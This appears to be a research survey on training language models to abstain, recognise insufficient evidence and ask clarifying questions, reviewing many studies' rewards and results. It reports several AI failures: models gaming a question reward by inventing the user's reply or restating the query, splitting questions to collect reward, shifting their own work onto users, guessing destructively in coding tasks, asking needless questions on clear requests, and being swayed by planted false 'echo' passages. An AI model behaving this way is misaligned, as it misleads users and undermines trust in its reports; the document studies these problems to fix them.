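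The effect also depends on the type of question. Excluding Hermes3, abstention didn't fall on questions with unknown answers, but it fell by about four points on both false premises and missing details. Questions with missing details were by far the hardest, and models abstained on only 28% of them without search and 22% with it. Searching for "What is the capital of Georgia?" will bring up pages that seem to answer the question but don't show that the user might have meant either the country or the US state.

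Models that reason at length wasted the most effort. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high nearly tripled its cost per correct response, from 517 to 1,492, while its accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a point and its abstention rate on unanswerable ones fell by about one point. A version of o4-mini built for long research tasks cost about 38,900 per correct response, 38 times as much as the ordinary version with search. The nine models with search averaged only 765. That is roughly 450 per question, less than the cost of a single search, so most of them can't have been searching excessively on a typical question.

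The cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high when the models searched a noisy collection of web pages instead of an up-to-date Wikipedia, because they kept searching. GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on an unanswerable question if the earlier questions in the conversation had been answerable.

The content of the search results affected abstention more than whether the model searched. Models abstained on 16–20% of the unanswerable questions when all the relevant documents seemed to support an answer, and on 89–99% when all of them suggested that there was no answer. These were different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Documents suggesting that there was no answer made up only 13–22% of the search results, probably because people write down what they know far more often than what nobody knows. Adding ten artificial documents of this kind per question to the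 collection raised abstention by less than four percentage points, possibly in part because the search engine ranked them too low.

Xie and colleagues had more success when they added examples of appropriate abstention to the prompt for six of the models. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by about two points. The improvement is several times larger than the loss that search caused in most models, so much of the problem lies in how models respond to the evidence they find. Even with the examples, the models answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

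## Getting a model to say that the evidence is not enough

When a search fails, the most accurate reply is often that the documents don't settle the question. This differs from "I don't know" because it is a claim about the documents, and a model can be very confident in it.

Take the claim that a town's library opened in 1920, and three passages that a search might return:

| Passage | Verdict on the claim |
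|---|---|
| "The library opened to readers in May 1920." | Supports it |
| "Building work ended in 1925, and the library opened the following year." | Refutes it |
| "By 1930 the library had 4,000 members, more than any other in the county." | Leaves it open |

A model that has read only the third passage should be nearly certain that the evidence is insufficient. It might put 97% on "leaves it open" and split the rest between the other verdicts, and it needs another document to settle the question. A model with low confidence might instead put 40% on "supports", 35% on "refutes" and 25% on "leaves it open", perhaps because the passage was long and confusing. That model needs to read the passage more carefully. Even if a model remembers from its original training that the library opened in 1920, it can still be right that this passage doesn't show it.

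*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that labelled 978 of 1,025 claims with insufficient evidence as either supported or contradicted. One of its models scored whether a sentence supported a claim, contradicted it or was neutral, but the program that turned these scores into verdicts compared only support with contradiction. For one medical claim, the model gave neutral a probability of 97%, but the verdict was "Support" because support scored slightly higher than contradiction.

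The distinction also affects what a trainer can reward. A grader can mark "The evidence is insufficient" right or wrong like any other answer, provided that somebody knows whether the documents settle the question, but it can't check "I don't know" against the documents because that answer makes no claim about them.

### Why models answer anyway

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines documents as sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question, and later work often cites this definition. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a page that gives the wrong birthday is still sufficient for a question about the birthday. This means a judge can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", a document that places Ali in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes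 sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Relevance is therefore the wrong test, as Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* argues, because a page can be entirely about Ali and still not answer the question.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult cases by this definition. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, produced with one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text. The researchers used Gemini to label standard test sets, and it labeled the documents insufficient for 55.4% of the questions from MuSiQue, even though those documents come with the dataset.

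Models abstained less when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop was appropriate, because many of the documents contained the answer. But when the documents were insufficient, the models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

One reason is that models fill gaps from memory, and this often works. The leading models in the study answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases where the documents were insufficient. Some of those answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in others the model supplied one missing link in a chain of facts. A trainer has to decide whether to allow such answers, which would suit a quiz player but not a fact-checker who has to cite a source. Joren and colleagues wanted to keep them, so they combined the sufficiency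 label with the model's own confidence to predict errors. Among the questions the model answered, the share it got right was 2–10% higher than with confidence alone, although the method didn't help Gemma 27B on MuSiQue.

Models also mistake related text for proof. The third library passage names the right building and a date in the right period, which may be enough for a careless reader to accept the claim. The opposite mistake is to count a claim as false merely because the evidence doesn't mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks facts written by language models, uses an explicit rule and three worked examples to prevent this, and explains that a simple judge would make the mistake without them.

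Finally, training includes few cases in which the right reply is that the evidence is not enough. Search agents mostly learn from question sets in which every question has an answer, and tests also contain few cases with insufficient evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) counted the evidence as insufficient whenever the search missed the matching fact-check article, which rarely happened. Systems can do very badly on such cases. In the second AVeriTeC competition, which uses real-world claims, no system scored above 0.1 on claims whose evidence was insufficient or conflicting, according to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026).

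### Training cases that teach a shortcut

The obvious remedy is to create more cases by removing evidence, as Damani and colleagues did with paragraphs from HotpotQA. How the trainer does this matters a great deal. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained fact-checking models on scientific claims and varied only the evidence in the "not enough information" cases. In one version, they replaced the evidence with a fixed placeholder. In others, they used an unrelated passage or a closely related one that didn't settle the claim.

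Models trained on placeholders recognised new placeholder cases perfectly, but never chose "not enough information" when given related but insufficient passages. This held for three models, each trained five times. They had learned to detect an empty field. Models trained on unrelated passages learned a slightly better shortcut, noticing a change of topic. One such model caught 22% of 54 difficult cases that people had checked, and wrongly accepted the claim in 57%.

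Larger models can lose a skill they already have. Before this training, Qwen2.5 7B caught 96% of the difficult cases, partly because it chose "not enough information" too often overall. After training on placeholders, it caught 1%. Training on a mix of all the types raised this to 86%, and the model then chose that verdict about as often as it should. These experiments used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, but a reward computed from the same labels would also reinforce the shortcut.

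Difficult cases need checking by hand, because the text that remains after the main evidence is removed may still support or refute the claim, and training on such cases would reward a model for overlooking evidence. Qiu and colleagues had two people review 250 closely related passages and found that 10.8% were unsuitable, for instance because they did support or refute the claim.

This may help explain a small experiment by an engineer who publishes as pranavc28. The engineer used GRPO to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and state its confidence. One run used 1,000 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. Another used 340 claims each from FEVER, VitaminC (built from revisions of Wikipedia pages) and ClimateFEVER (climate science).

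The reward had seven parts. The largest gave 2 points for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. To stop the model from overusing "not enough information", another part subtracted 2 more points if it chose that label when evidence existed and the claim was supported or refuted. If only one other label is plausible, choosing "not enough information" has the higher expected reward from these two parts once the probability that it is correct exceeds 62.5%. Smaller parts covered confidence, consistency and format.

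| Training data | Test set | Accuracy: before → after | Change in recall of "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | FEVER | 66.0% → 72.4% | +14.9 points |
| FEVER only | VitaminC | 70.6% → 69.6% | −0.6 |
| FEVER only | ClimateFEVER | 60.3% → 59.1% | −0.2 |
| All three | FEVER | 66.0% → 79.7% | +29.3 |
| All three | VitaminC | 70.6% → 69.5% | −1.5 |
| All three | ClimateFEVER | 60.3% → 59.1% | +0.2 |

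Recall here means the share of claims lacking enough evidence that the model labelled correctly. Only the changes on FEVER were statistically significant. The second run had trained on all three datasets, so its failure on two of them doesn't support the engineer's conclusion that the skill doesn't carry over to new subjects. The model may have needed more examples of those kinds. It may also have learned a quirk of FEVER. The engineer's extra penalty applied only "when evidence exists", which suggests that some examples came with no evidence. Qiu and colleagues found that a model trained on FEVER with placeholders scored zero on related but insufficient passages.

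The confidence scores didn't improve along with the labels. Their AUROC on FEVER was 0.43 before training and at most 0.48 after it, where 0.5 is chance, so the model tended to state slightly higher confidence when it was wrong. This was one engineer's test of one model, but it shows that a model can get better at recognising insufficient evidence without getting better at judging its own answers.

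### Noticing a gap and still answering

A model can recognise that information is missing and still answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured recognition and abstention separately. They used questions on maths, science, history and medical diagnosis, some of which left out necessary facts. A judge model checked whether each model's reasoning identified the missing facts and whether its final answer was an abstention.

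The researchers compared ordinary GRPO with a method they call Judge-Then-Solve, in which the model must first write whether the question is answerable. If it writes "unanswerable", it has to stop and abstain. In training, the model learns the format by imitating 1,091 examples. GRPO then rewards it for following the format, acting in line with its own verdict and getting the result right.

| Model | Training | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Right on complete questions |
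|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| | Prompt only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| | GRPO | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| | Prompt only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| | GRPO | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

Judge-Then-Solve made the models act on missing information nearly every time they detected it. It also lowered accuracy on complete questions by four or five points, mostly because the models refused to answer some of them. Qwen3 detected missing information only slightly more often with this training than with the prompt, which told the model to check first that it had all the necessary information, and it still missed more than a quarter of the cases. The prompt produced about as many abstentions as ordinary GRPO, so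 it is worth trying before paying for a training run.

The reward in both methods separates missing information from difficulty. If information is missing, abstaining earns 1 and answering earns 0. If the question is complete, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. Difficulty alone therefore never justifies abstaining. Suppose the model thinks that information is missing with probability u, and that it would get a complete version right with probability p. Abstaining has the higher expected reward when

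u > (1 + p)/(2 + p).

This threshold is 50% for a question the model can't solve and 67% for one it is sure to solve. The model has to be confident that something is missing, whereas under a plain three-way reward it only has to doubt its answer. The trainer needs a label for every question, which Gu and colleagues had because their training questions came in complete and incomplete versions.

### What search training does to abstention

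A search agent has a harder task, because it has to find the evidence before it can judge whether there is enough. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, tested this by editing the documents that an agent searches. They started with 21 million Wikipedia passages and 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each with a known passage containing the answer. In one condition they removed that passage. They then searched up to four times for remaining copies of the answer, removed the related passages that contained it, and dropped any question for which they couldn't confirm that the answer was gone.

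They then trained Qwen2.5 7B with the Search-R1 method, which rewards only a correct final answer, using a prompt that allowed the model to abstain. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of the questions whose evidence was missing. Within 100 training steps, that rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs. This effect is expected of any reward that scores answers only as right or wrong.

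The untrained model wasn't good at recognising missing evidence, though. All the models in this comparison abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was gone than when it was there, so most of the abstentions that training removed had little to do with the evidence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because an agent that fails to find an existing passage should abstain just as it should when the passage is gone. Comparing attempts that retrieved the passage with attempts that didn't would be more informative.

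Yang and colleagues also tested what agents accept as evidence. They left the real passage in place and added up to eight paraphrased passages, which they call echoes, that simply stated a false answer. Eight echoes overturned 58–73% of previously correct answers, depending on the model. Echoes of the true answer raised accuracy just as readily. With echoes present, Search-R1 averaged 1.9 searches per question instead of 2.5, because it stopped at the first passage that stated an answer.

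Agents handled the conflict much better when they found the real passage. On questions they had originally answered correctly, they switched to the false answer 25–34% of the time if they had retrieved that passage and 70–85% of the time if they hadn't. But when eight echoes filled the top results, they retrieved it in only 20–31% of attempts, so much of the failure comes from stopping the search too early.

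### How EchoSpec repairs it

EchoSpec trains the agent on edited document collections in which the right response is known. Some edits add copies of the real passage, echoes of the true answer or echoes of a false one, and the right answer stays the same. Others rewrite the real passage to give a different answer, and the right answer changes with it. Others delete the evidence, and the right response is to abstain. The true and false echoes differ only in the answer they give, so the model can't tell them apart by style.

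Training starts with imitation, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never searches past the echoes. A 32-billion-parameter model first attempts the questions with a hint that names the articles leading to the answer. The researchers keep only attempts that found the real passage and answered correctly, or that abstained after at least three searches when the evidence was missing. They also discard any attempt that mentions the hint or looks up an article before the retrieved text has led to it. The smaller model then learns to imitate the remaining 3,582 attempts without seeing the hint.

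The second stage is reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, real passage retrieved | 1 |
| Right answer, real passage not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Abstains when the evidence is gone | 1 |
| Abstains when the evidence exists | 0 |
| Anything else | −0.1 |

The agent earns a separate bonus for retrieving the real passage and the articles leading to it. The bonus depends only on what the agent found, so it encourages searching without favoring either answering or abstaining. The researchers subtract the group's average reward from each reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. When they did divide, the model abstained on 61–79% of the answerable questions within 50 steps.

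Most of the caution comes from the cases with deleted evidence, since the error penalty is only 0.1. If the evidence is certain to exist and the agent has found it, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right exceeds 9%. But suppose the agent hasn't found the real passage and its best guess has a 50% chance of being right if the evidence exists. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward as soon as the chance that the evidence was deleted exceeds about 6%. An experiment without the imitation stage fits this explanation. With no error penalty, the model still abstained on 31.3% of the questions with deleted evidence, and raising the penalty to 0.2 increased this only to 44.9%.

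The next table gives the main results. The last two columns are averages over seven ordinary test sets.

| Model | Training | Abstained, evidence deleted | Switched to false answer, eight echoes | Right | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 49.2% | 58.8% | 28.8% | 41.1% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 1.4% | 67.7% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| | EchoSpec | 37.6% | 28.9% | 34.9% | 47.1% |
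| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 5.0% | 70.0% | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 2.8% | 66.7% | 41.7% | 42.7% |
| | EchoSpec | 52.5% | 30.6% | 36.7% | 55.4% |

EchoSpec is much better at reducing false echoes than at teaching abstention. The trained Qwen model abstained on 27.8% of questions when the evidence was present, only about 10 points less than when it was deleted. That is at the top of the range for the models tested earlier, and the untrained Qwen model abstained more often when the evidence was deleted. The Llama model did better, abstaining on 25.0% of questions with the evidence and 52.5% without it, but that result comes from a single training run.

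The abstentions on ordinary questions were sensible. The Llama model declined to answer about a third of these questions, and the version trained with a right-or-wrong reward got 80% of the declined questions wrong. At an error penalty of λ = 1, though, the Qwen model would do slightly better by always abstaining, because fewer than half of its answers were right.

Abstention also depended on the style of the echoes. When the Qwen model faced eight false echoes and missed the real passage, it abstained 30.6% of the time if the echoes came from the same model that wrote the training echoes. When they came from an unfamiliar model, it abstained 15.2% of the time and followed the false answer more often.

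### Using the model's own success rate

Most trainers have no record of which passage answers each question. Two methods instead base the reward for abstaining on how often the model succeeds, as KARL does for answers from memory.

In *BAPO*, "I don't know" earns 0.5 points only if none of the eight attempts at a question is right. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that this rule alone led the model to give up too easily, so they added two switches. The first keeps the reward for abstaining off early in training, unless abstentions fall below 5% of responses and risk disappearing. It turns the reward on once accuracy on a validation set has stopped improving for five steps. From then on, the second switch turns the reward off for any question on which the eight attempts produced at least four different answers, because the model is still exploring. If a group of attempts contains neither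 a right answer nor an abstention, the method samples the question again, up to twice.

On four sets of multi-step questions, Qwen2.5 7B trained with ordinary GRPO answered 51.7% correctly on average and never abstained. Trained with BAPO, it answered 50.5% correctly and abstained on about 14%, so its error rate fell by roughly 12 points and its accuracy by about one. Given five attempts, the GRPO model failed on 77% of the questions that the BAPO model abstained on.

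*To Answer or to Abstain* gives abstaining the reward of 1 − p^γ described earlier, where p is the model's prior success rate on the question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues call γ the courage factor. At their preferred value of 0.2, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once the chance of being right exceeds about 25%, compared with 50% at γ = 1. The adjustment for excess refusals can make the reward for abstaining negative. If the expected abstention rate, based on the success rates, is 20% and the model abstains on 60% of a batch, the reward for abstaining on a question with p = 0.3 falls from 0.21 to about −0.39.

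After an imitation stage, setting γ to 0.2 raised the share of given answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. The researchers' summary score, the harmonic mean of those two measures, rose from 55.6 to 58.5.

Both groups chose summary scores that favour answering. The next table applies an error penalty of λ = 1 instead. The methods used different models and test questions, so only rows for the same method can be compared.

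| Method | Setting | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Utility at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAPO, 3B model | No abstention reward | 45.1% | 0% | 54.9% | −0.10 |
| | Full method | 44.8% | 16.8% | 38.4% | +0.06 |
| | Always 0.5 for abstaining | 30.6% | 53.1% | 16.3% | +0.14 |
| *To Answer or to Abstain*, 7B model | γ = 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | +0.12 |
| | γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | +0.25 |
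| | γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | +0.30 |

The settings that the researchers rejected as too cautious score best here. For both methods, the preferred setting scores higher than the more cautious one only if an error subtracts less than about 0.6 of what a correct answer adds. BAPO's switches prevent a large loss of correct answers, so they suit someone who wants an agent that keeps trying, but not a use in which errors do much harm.

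Neither reward depends on whether the retrieved documents settle the question. In BAPO, if one attempt finds the right page and another finds nothing useful, the second earns no credit for admitting it, because the first succeeded. *To Answer or to Abstain* handles this case better. On a question with p = 0.3, abstaining earns 0.21. That is more than a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns on average after a failed search, but less than an answer that is likely to be right earns after a good one. The model can therefore learn to decide whether to answer based on what it found. However, Zhang, Fan and colleagues removed training questions that the model always got wrong, which are some of the clearest examples of when to abstain.

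Yang and colleagues later tested the model released with *To Answer or to Abstain* on one of their question sets with deleted evidence, and it never abstained. In about 60% of cases it was still trying to search when it reached the test's limit of four searches, though its training had allowed up to 20 turns. Doubling the limit to eight raised abstention only to about half a percent, so the shorter limit explains little of the result. The model also abstained on at most about 1% of ordinary questions in these tests, far below the 19% that Zhang, Fan and colleagues report for their preferred setting. The prompt, the search setup or the choice of released model may therefore also have affected the result.

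## Training a model to spot a flawed question and ask for what is missing

Some questions have no answer as they stand, however much a model knows or searches. Take a school maths problem: Julie's speech must last between 30 and 45 minutes, and she speaks at 150 words per minute, so how long should the text be? Anything from 4,500 to 6,750 words will do. If the problem leaves out the speaking rate, a model might reply in three ways:

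| Reply | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| "Between 3,900 and 5,850 words." | A precise answer that depends on an invented rate of 130 words per minute |
| "I don't know." | No false answer, but no idea what went wrong |
| "How many words per minute does Julie speak?" | A way to get the problem solved |

A model should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous or missing a number, but it should correct a false premise, because the user has no missing fact to supply. In either case the model has to find the flaw, and it can't locate it from low confidence alone.

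### What ordinary training does to flawed problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, produced such problems in bulk. They started with DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 maths problems that includes the one about Julie's speech, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to introduce flaws. It could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add impossible conditions, ask about something the problem never mentions, or delete the question itself. It could also skip problems that didn't suit any of these changes. Two of the researchers checked 300 of its attempts and judged 87% successful.

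The researchers then trained four models on the original problems with a right-or-wrong reward, although every prompt gave the model the option of saying "I don't know". Qwen2.5 7B Instruct abstained on 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP test set before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also abstained less, but their rates were already low, with none averaging above about 20% on unanswerable questions before training.

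Next, they replaced 10% of the training problems with spoiled ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a point. The table compares the two kinds of training. The last column gives the average across five sets of ordinary maths problems.

| Model | Abstained, UMWP | Abstained, spoiled problems | Abstained, SelfAware | Right, ordinary maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
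| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

The reward on ordinary problems hadn't changed, and an abstention still earned the same as an error. Adding questions on which abstaining was the right response was therefore enough to restore abstention in the three larger models, without any error penalty. This helps answer a question the Tülu results left open by showing that the choice of training questions matters a great deal, whatever the reward.

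The smallest model needed a mix with 30% spoiled problems, perhaps because it abstained too rarely for training to reinforce the behavior. For Qwen2.5 7B, raising the share to 50% increased abstention to about 95% but lowered accuracy on ordinary problems from about 55% to 45%.

SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, as well as 2,337 answerable ones. Shi and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions, and they take the high abstention rates as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything other than maths would have scored just as well.

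### Rewarding the explanation as well as the refusal

Shi and colleagues' reward teaches a model to say only "I don't know", as in the Julie example. *Abstain-R1* adds a reward for explaining what is wrong with the question. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, and a correct explanation of the flaw earns another 0.7. On an answerable problem, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1.

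One problem gives an equation that determines a positive number x and then asks for x² + y without defining y. A model that abstains and asks what y stands for gets the full point. If it abstains but asks whether the equation has only one solution, it gets 0.3 points because it has misidentified the flaw.

The extra reward also affects how sure a model must be that a problem is flawed before it makes sense to abstain. If the model can always explain the flaw, the thresholds are 50–67%, the same as under Gu and colleagues' reward for spotting missing information. If it can never explain the flaw, they rise to 77–87%. The reward therefore discourages a model from calling a problem flawed when it can't say how.

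During training, a small language model grades each explanation against a reference, and it is much stricter than OpenAI's o4-mini. In a sample of 174 explanations, o4-mini accepted 153 and the small model accepted 61, of which o4-mini also accepted 59. This strictness makes the reward harder to exploit, but a model that is just starting this training very rarely earns the 0.7 points, so the researchers first had it imitate worked examples. They used o4-mini for the final scores, and it agreed with human judgements on 86 of 100 explanations.

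The next table gives results for Qwen2.5 3B on *Abstain-R1*'s own test set, which covers maths, medicine, ethics and general knowledge.

| Training | Right, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Explained the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| None, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
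| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Without imitation | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Without the reward for explaining | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Without unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The full method's 3B model explained more flaws than the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which explained 50.1%. The reward for explaining contributed a little to this. When the model abstained on an unanswerable question, it correctly explained the flaw 81% of the time with the reward and 78% without it. Most of that skill came from the imitation stage, and five examples in the prompt already produced much of the behaviour.

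The last row also shows that including unanswerable problems in training lowered accuracy on answerable ones by ten percentage points, compared with the same training without them. This loss isn't visible in a comparison with the untrained model. The penalty for abstaining on answerable problems kept the loss from growing. When the researchers removed that penalty, the model abstained on 36% of the answerable problems.

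### Why single-turn rewards discourage asking

Explaining the flaw in a question helps only if the user can then supply what is missing, and a reward based only on the model's first reply doesn't take that into account. Suppose a town has two libraries and a user asks when "the library" closes. If the user is equally likely to mean either one, and a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess scores 0.5 points on average. Asking "Which library do you mean?" scores zero because it doesn't give a closing time. If the grader waits for the user's reply and scores the model's next answer instead, asking will nearly always lead to a full point.

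Human raters who compare only first replies can make the same mistake. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) reports that models performed better when trained on preferences that took the next turn into account. *CollabLLM* (2025) applies rewards based on future turns to collaboration more generally.

During training, the model often asks many thousands of questions, so researchers usually have another language model play the user and answer them. They give this simulated user the full request, and it reveals the missing details only when asked. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, GPT-4o supplies the missing detail if the model's question means the same as a reference question, and otherwise replies "irrelevant".

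### Putting a price on each question

Users have limited patience, so the reward in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the final answer's accuracy, scored from 0 to 100, minus α points for asking a question and β points for each word of the answer. For the two libraries, a question might raise expected accuracy from 50 to 95, so it would be worth asking if α were below 45.

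The researchers stated both penalties in the prompt and trained Gemma 2 9B to choose among answering directly, covering several interpretations in one answer, and asking a question first. They used reinforced self-training, which samples many conversations and trains the model to imitate the best ones. A lucky guess can look like the best conversation because it is right and incurs no penalty. The researchers therefore averaged each strategy's score over every interpretation of the request and kept only conversations that used the strategy with the highest average.

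One of Berant and colleagues' test questions is how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. On questions from this set, the trained model asked for clarification 55% of the time when there was no penalty for asking, 43% when the penalty was 2 points and 18% when it was 20. It also adjusted smoothly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was only given the penalties in its prompt, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50% of the time. Like He and colleagues' work on stated thresholds, this result shows that a model can learn to act on a number in its prompt even if it ignores such numbers at first.

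### When to ask and what to ask

Grading the whole conversation doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to ask clarifying questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on questions about financial tables. In a typical ambiguous query, the user asks for a figure without saying which year. The model could ask up to three clarifying questions, but it asked very few when rewarded only for its final answer.

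They therefore added two rewards. The first, an ambiguity bonus, adds 0.3 points when the model asks about an ambiguous query and subtracts 0.3 when it answers an ambiguous query straight away or asks about a clear one. The second, an information reward, measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward grows with the logarithm of the ratio. If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.4, before scaling.

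| Reward | Answer score | Asked, ambiguous queries | Asked, clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information reward | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With ambiguity bonus | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus mostly determined how often the model asked questions, while the information reward made those questions more useful. After its imitation stage, the model never asked anything, so training on final answers had few questions to reinforce. The same problem kept Granite from learning to abstain.

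A model trained with the full method still asks for clarification too often. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly three in five of the model's questions are about queries that were already clear. The bonus also requires every training query to be labeled as ambiguous or clear.

### How a model can game a reward for questions

A model rewarded for asking questions can learn to produce text that resembles a useful question. Li and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote a question and then made up the user's answer, and sometimes merely restated the query.

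Rewarding each turn can also encourage a model to split its questions across turns. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) gave a judge model a checklist of the facts missing from each request. At each turn before the last, a question that covers part of the list earns 0.8 points, one that covers all of it earns 1, and one that covers none loses 0.8. Answering too early loses 2 points. If a trainer adds up these rewards over a conversation, asking about two missing facts in separate turns earns 1.6 points, while asking about both at once earns only 1.

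Training raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on incomplete requests from 33% to 62%. But on a separate set of tasks, the share of clear requests that the model answered without asking a question fell from 100% to 63%. That set seems to have included only about eight clear requests.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a version on requests that contained confident false claims. It corrected every false claim before answering in 89% of cases, up from 19%, but it asked at least one unnecessary question in 46% of conversations. Its accuracy on these requests rose from 44% to 55%, below the 63% achieved by the version trained on missing facts. Noticing a false premise evidently doesn't ensure a correct answer. The same judge supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gains may reflect that judge's preferences. The paper also reports that the false-premise version scored 99.2% on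 a medical exam, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%, which is hard to believe of a 7B model.

Other researchers guard against pointless questions by tying the reward to results. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) gives credit for questions only if the final answer is right. This removes the incentive to ask for the sake of asking, but a good question gets no credit if a careless mistake follows it. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards each question for the new information it brings out and subtracts a per-turn penalty if the question makes no progress. Learning when to stop asking may be harder than learning what to ask, as *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) found with its model.

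### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

A coding agent that guesses can change or delete the wrong thing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used configurations of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on vague instructions for managing software systems. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the target was ambiguous. Signs that a mistake could do widespread damage had little effect on their behaviour.

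Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained an 8B model to ask questions on behalf of a separate coding agent. They removed details from real bug reports and had GPT-5 play the user, with access to the full report. Using the agent's success as the reward would have meant running it for up to 30 steps after every set of questions, so they scored the questions themselves on four points:

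- The report doesn't already contain the answer.
- The question is specific to this bug.
- The user can answer it.
- It asks for the kind of information that most affects success, such as an error message.

Each score except the last must reach a minimum before the next one counts. Otherwise, a model could score well on answerability by asking for facts already in the report or asking every user which software version they have.

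| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained 8B model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| The same, without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| None needed (full report) | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model fixed about as many bugs as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. Its lead of three bugs out of 250 is too small to mean much. Without the answerability reward, the questions were almost useless, because they were often about internal details of the software that a user wouldn't know. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer, but a real user may know more or less than what is in it.

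In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 36B model to find the parts of a program that needed changing. The agent lost 0.1 points for a question the simulated user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that would require work, such as reading the code. It earned a small bonus if it asked only easy questions. On vague requests, its task score rose from 38.6 to 56.3, and the share of conversations that took little effort from the user rose from 44% to 76%. When trained without the rewards and penalties for user effort, the agent scored 53.4 on the task, and the low-effort share fell to 38% because it increasingly handed its own work to the user.

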